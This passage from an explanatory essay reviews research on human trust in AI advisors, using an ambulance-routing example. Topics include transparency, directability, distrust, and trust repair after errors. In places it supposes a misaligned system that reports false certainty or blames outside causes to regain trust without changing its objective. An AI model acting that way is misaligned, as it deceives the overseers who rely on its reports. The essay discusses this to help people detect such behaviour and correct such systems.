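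Other recent work is similarly mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with an AI system's help. The system's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation changed how much its confidence mattered. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing people the steps in a language model's decision process encouraged critical thinking but overloaded them, and did not improve the team's performance.

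People can also keep trusting a system too little after learning how accurate it is. In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the researchers told participants that the system had been right about 76% of the time, but participants were right only half the time after seeing its answers. If the system's usual accuracy held for these puzzles, they would have done much better by always following it.

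### When the goal changes during a task

A system can become misaligned without changing, because the team's priorities can change. Suppose one of the region's two ambulances breaks down during the storm. Losing the other would leave nobody to collect the injured, so the crew and the planners raise their rate from ten minutes per point of risk to fifteen. A system that still uses ten minutes was aligned an hour earlier, but it will now reject a twelve-minute detour that avoids one point of risk, even though the crew would want to take it. Earlier tests are still good evidence of the system's rate, but the crew no longer wants that rate.

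The National Academies committee expects such changes to be common in complex work, and argues that team members may have to set aside their initial goals and align quickly with new ones. It recommends designing for both transparency and *directability*, each side's ability to influence the other's behaviour. A crew that can see the rate of ten minutes but cannot change it has transparency without directability. A crew that can change the rate could then repeat the short test, this time with detours of twelve and eighteen minutes.

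The system must also be able to influence the crew, because it may have information they lack, such as a reading from the upstream gauge. This is risky if the system's goals are uncertain. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time but another person's only 65% of the time. The system should therefore be able to give the crew new facts easily, but a person should have to agree before the system changes the team's priorities.

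Someone also has to decide whose goals the AI should put first. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee are developing criteria for what they call responsivity, the ability to anticipate what a situation needs and respond usefully. One criterion is that a machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the local goals of the person working with it. If appropriate, it can also report its uncertainty about whether it is aligned with the shared goals.

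Under this criterion, the system might send the ambulance across the region while its crew wants to stay with the people in the next street. That could be the right decision, but the crew would need to know in advance that the commander's goals take priority, or it may mistake the assignment for misalignment. The system's uncertainty report is useful mainly when the uncertainty is high, because the crew then knows to renegotiate. A report of low uncertainty is less useful because a system with the wrong objective could also report that it was certain.

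### Distrust as a separate attitude

Distrust, in the National Academies' sense, is active suspicion, whereas low trust may only mean that a person has few reasons to rely on a system. The committee cites evidence that the two are related but separate, so a person can hold both attitudes towards the same system. It also notes that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust ratings tend to split into two clusters, which differences in personality don't explain well. The committee's working hypothesis is that people switch between looking for reasons to trust and looking for signs of hostile behaviour.

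A team's response should depend on why it doubts the system. A crew that doubts the system's skill can compare its flood forecasts with the river gauge. If the crew suspects that someone has hacked the system, it also has to check whether the gauge readings reach the screen through that system and, if they do, get them another way. A crew answering a single question about trust cannot report that it relies on the forecasts but suspects the assignments.

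### Repair after an error or a breach of loyalty

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes several ways a robot can try to restore trust. It can apologize and ask for forgiveness, deny blame, or explain why the violation happened. Results have been mixed, and may depend on the type of violation, how serious it was, when the robot attempts the repair, and how often it has failed before.

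An apology can help when people blame a failure on lack of skill, but failures of integrity seem harder to repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a study in which no strategy fully restored people's trust in a robot's integrity, although the robot kept committing violations, which may have left too little time for trust to recover. The paper also describes an experiment in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave a reason. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed an outside cause and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity.

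*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites an explanation from research on how people judge each other, in which one impressive success is good evidence of skill because an incompetent person would be unlikely to manage it. One honest act is much weaker evidence of integrity, because dishonest people often act honestly too, but one betrayal is strong evidence against it. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that have behaved well mostly in situations that don't test their goals.

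These experiments measure whether people regain trust, without testing whether that trust is warranted. Blaming an outside cause is useful to a misaligned system because it restores trust without requiring any change in the system's objective. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites findings that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate, and that a broken promise reduces trust in a robot more than simpler attempts at repair do. The larger loss seems reasonable, since a broken promise is itself evidence about the robot.

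Suppose a crew is 95% confident that its system is aligned, then learns that the system sent the ambulance through a flooded underpass. If an aligned system would do this by mistake on 2% of such nights and a misaligned one would do it on 60%, the crew's confidence should fall to about 39%. That is too low to delegate to the system on flooded nights, even with both safeguards in the table above.

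The system reports that the gauge was stuck and showed a risk of 0.5% instead of 3%. The crew can check this explanation by having engineers inspect the gauge and run the night again with the correct reading. If the system uses the crew's rate of ten minutes, it will now choose the ridge road, but if it uses a rate of four minutes, it will choose the underpass again.

If the gauge was the cause, the crew can restore the system's authority fairly quickly, once it has a working gauge and has checked some of the new readings. If the priorities were wrong, engineers have to correct the rate and confirm that nothing else overrides it, and the crew has to test the system again on divergent nights. In the meantime, the crew can keep using the system's flood forecasts and have a person choose the route.
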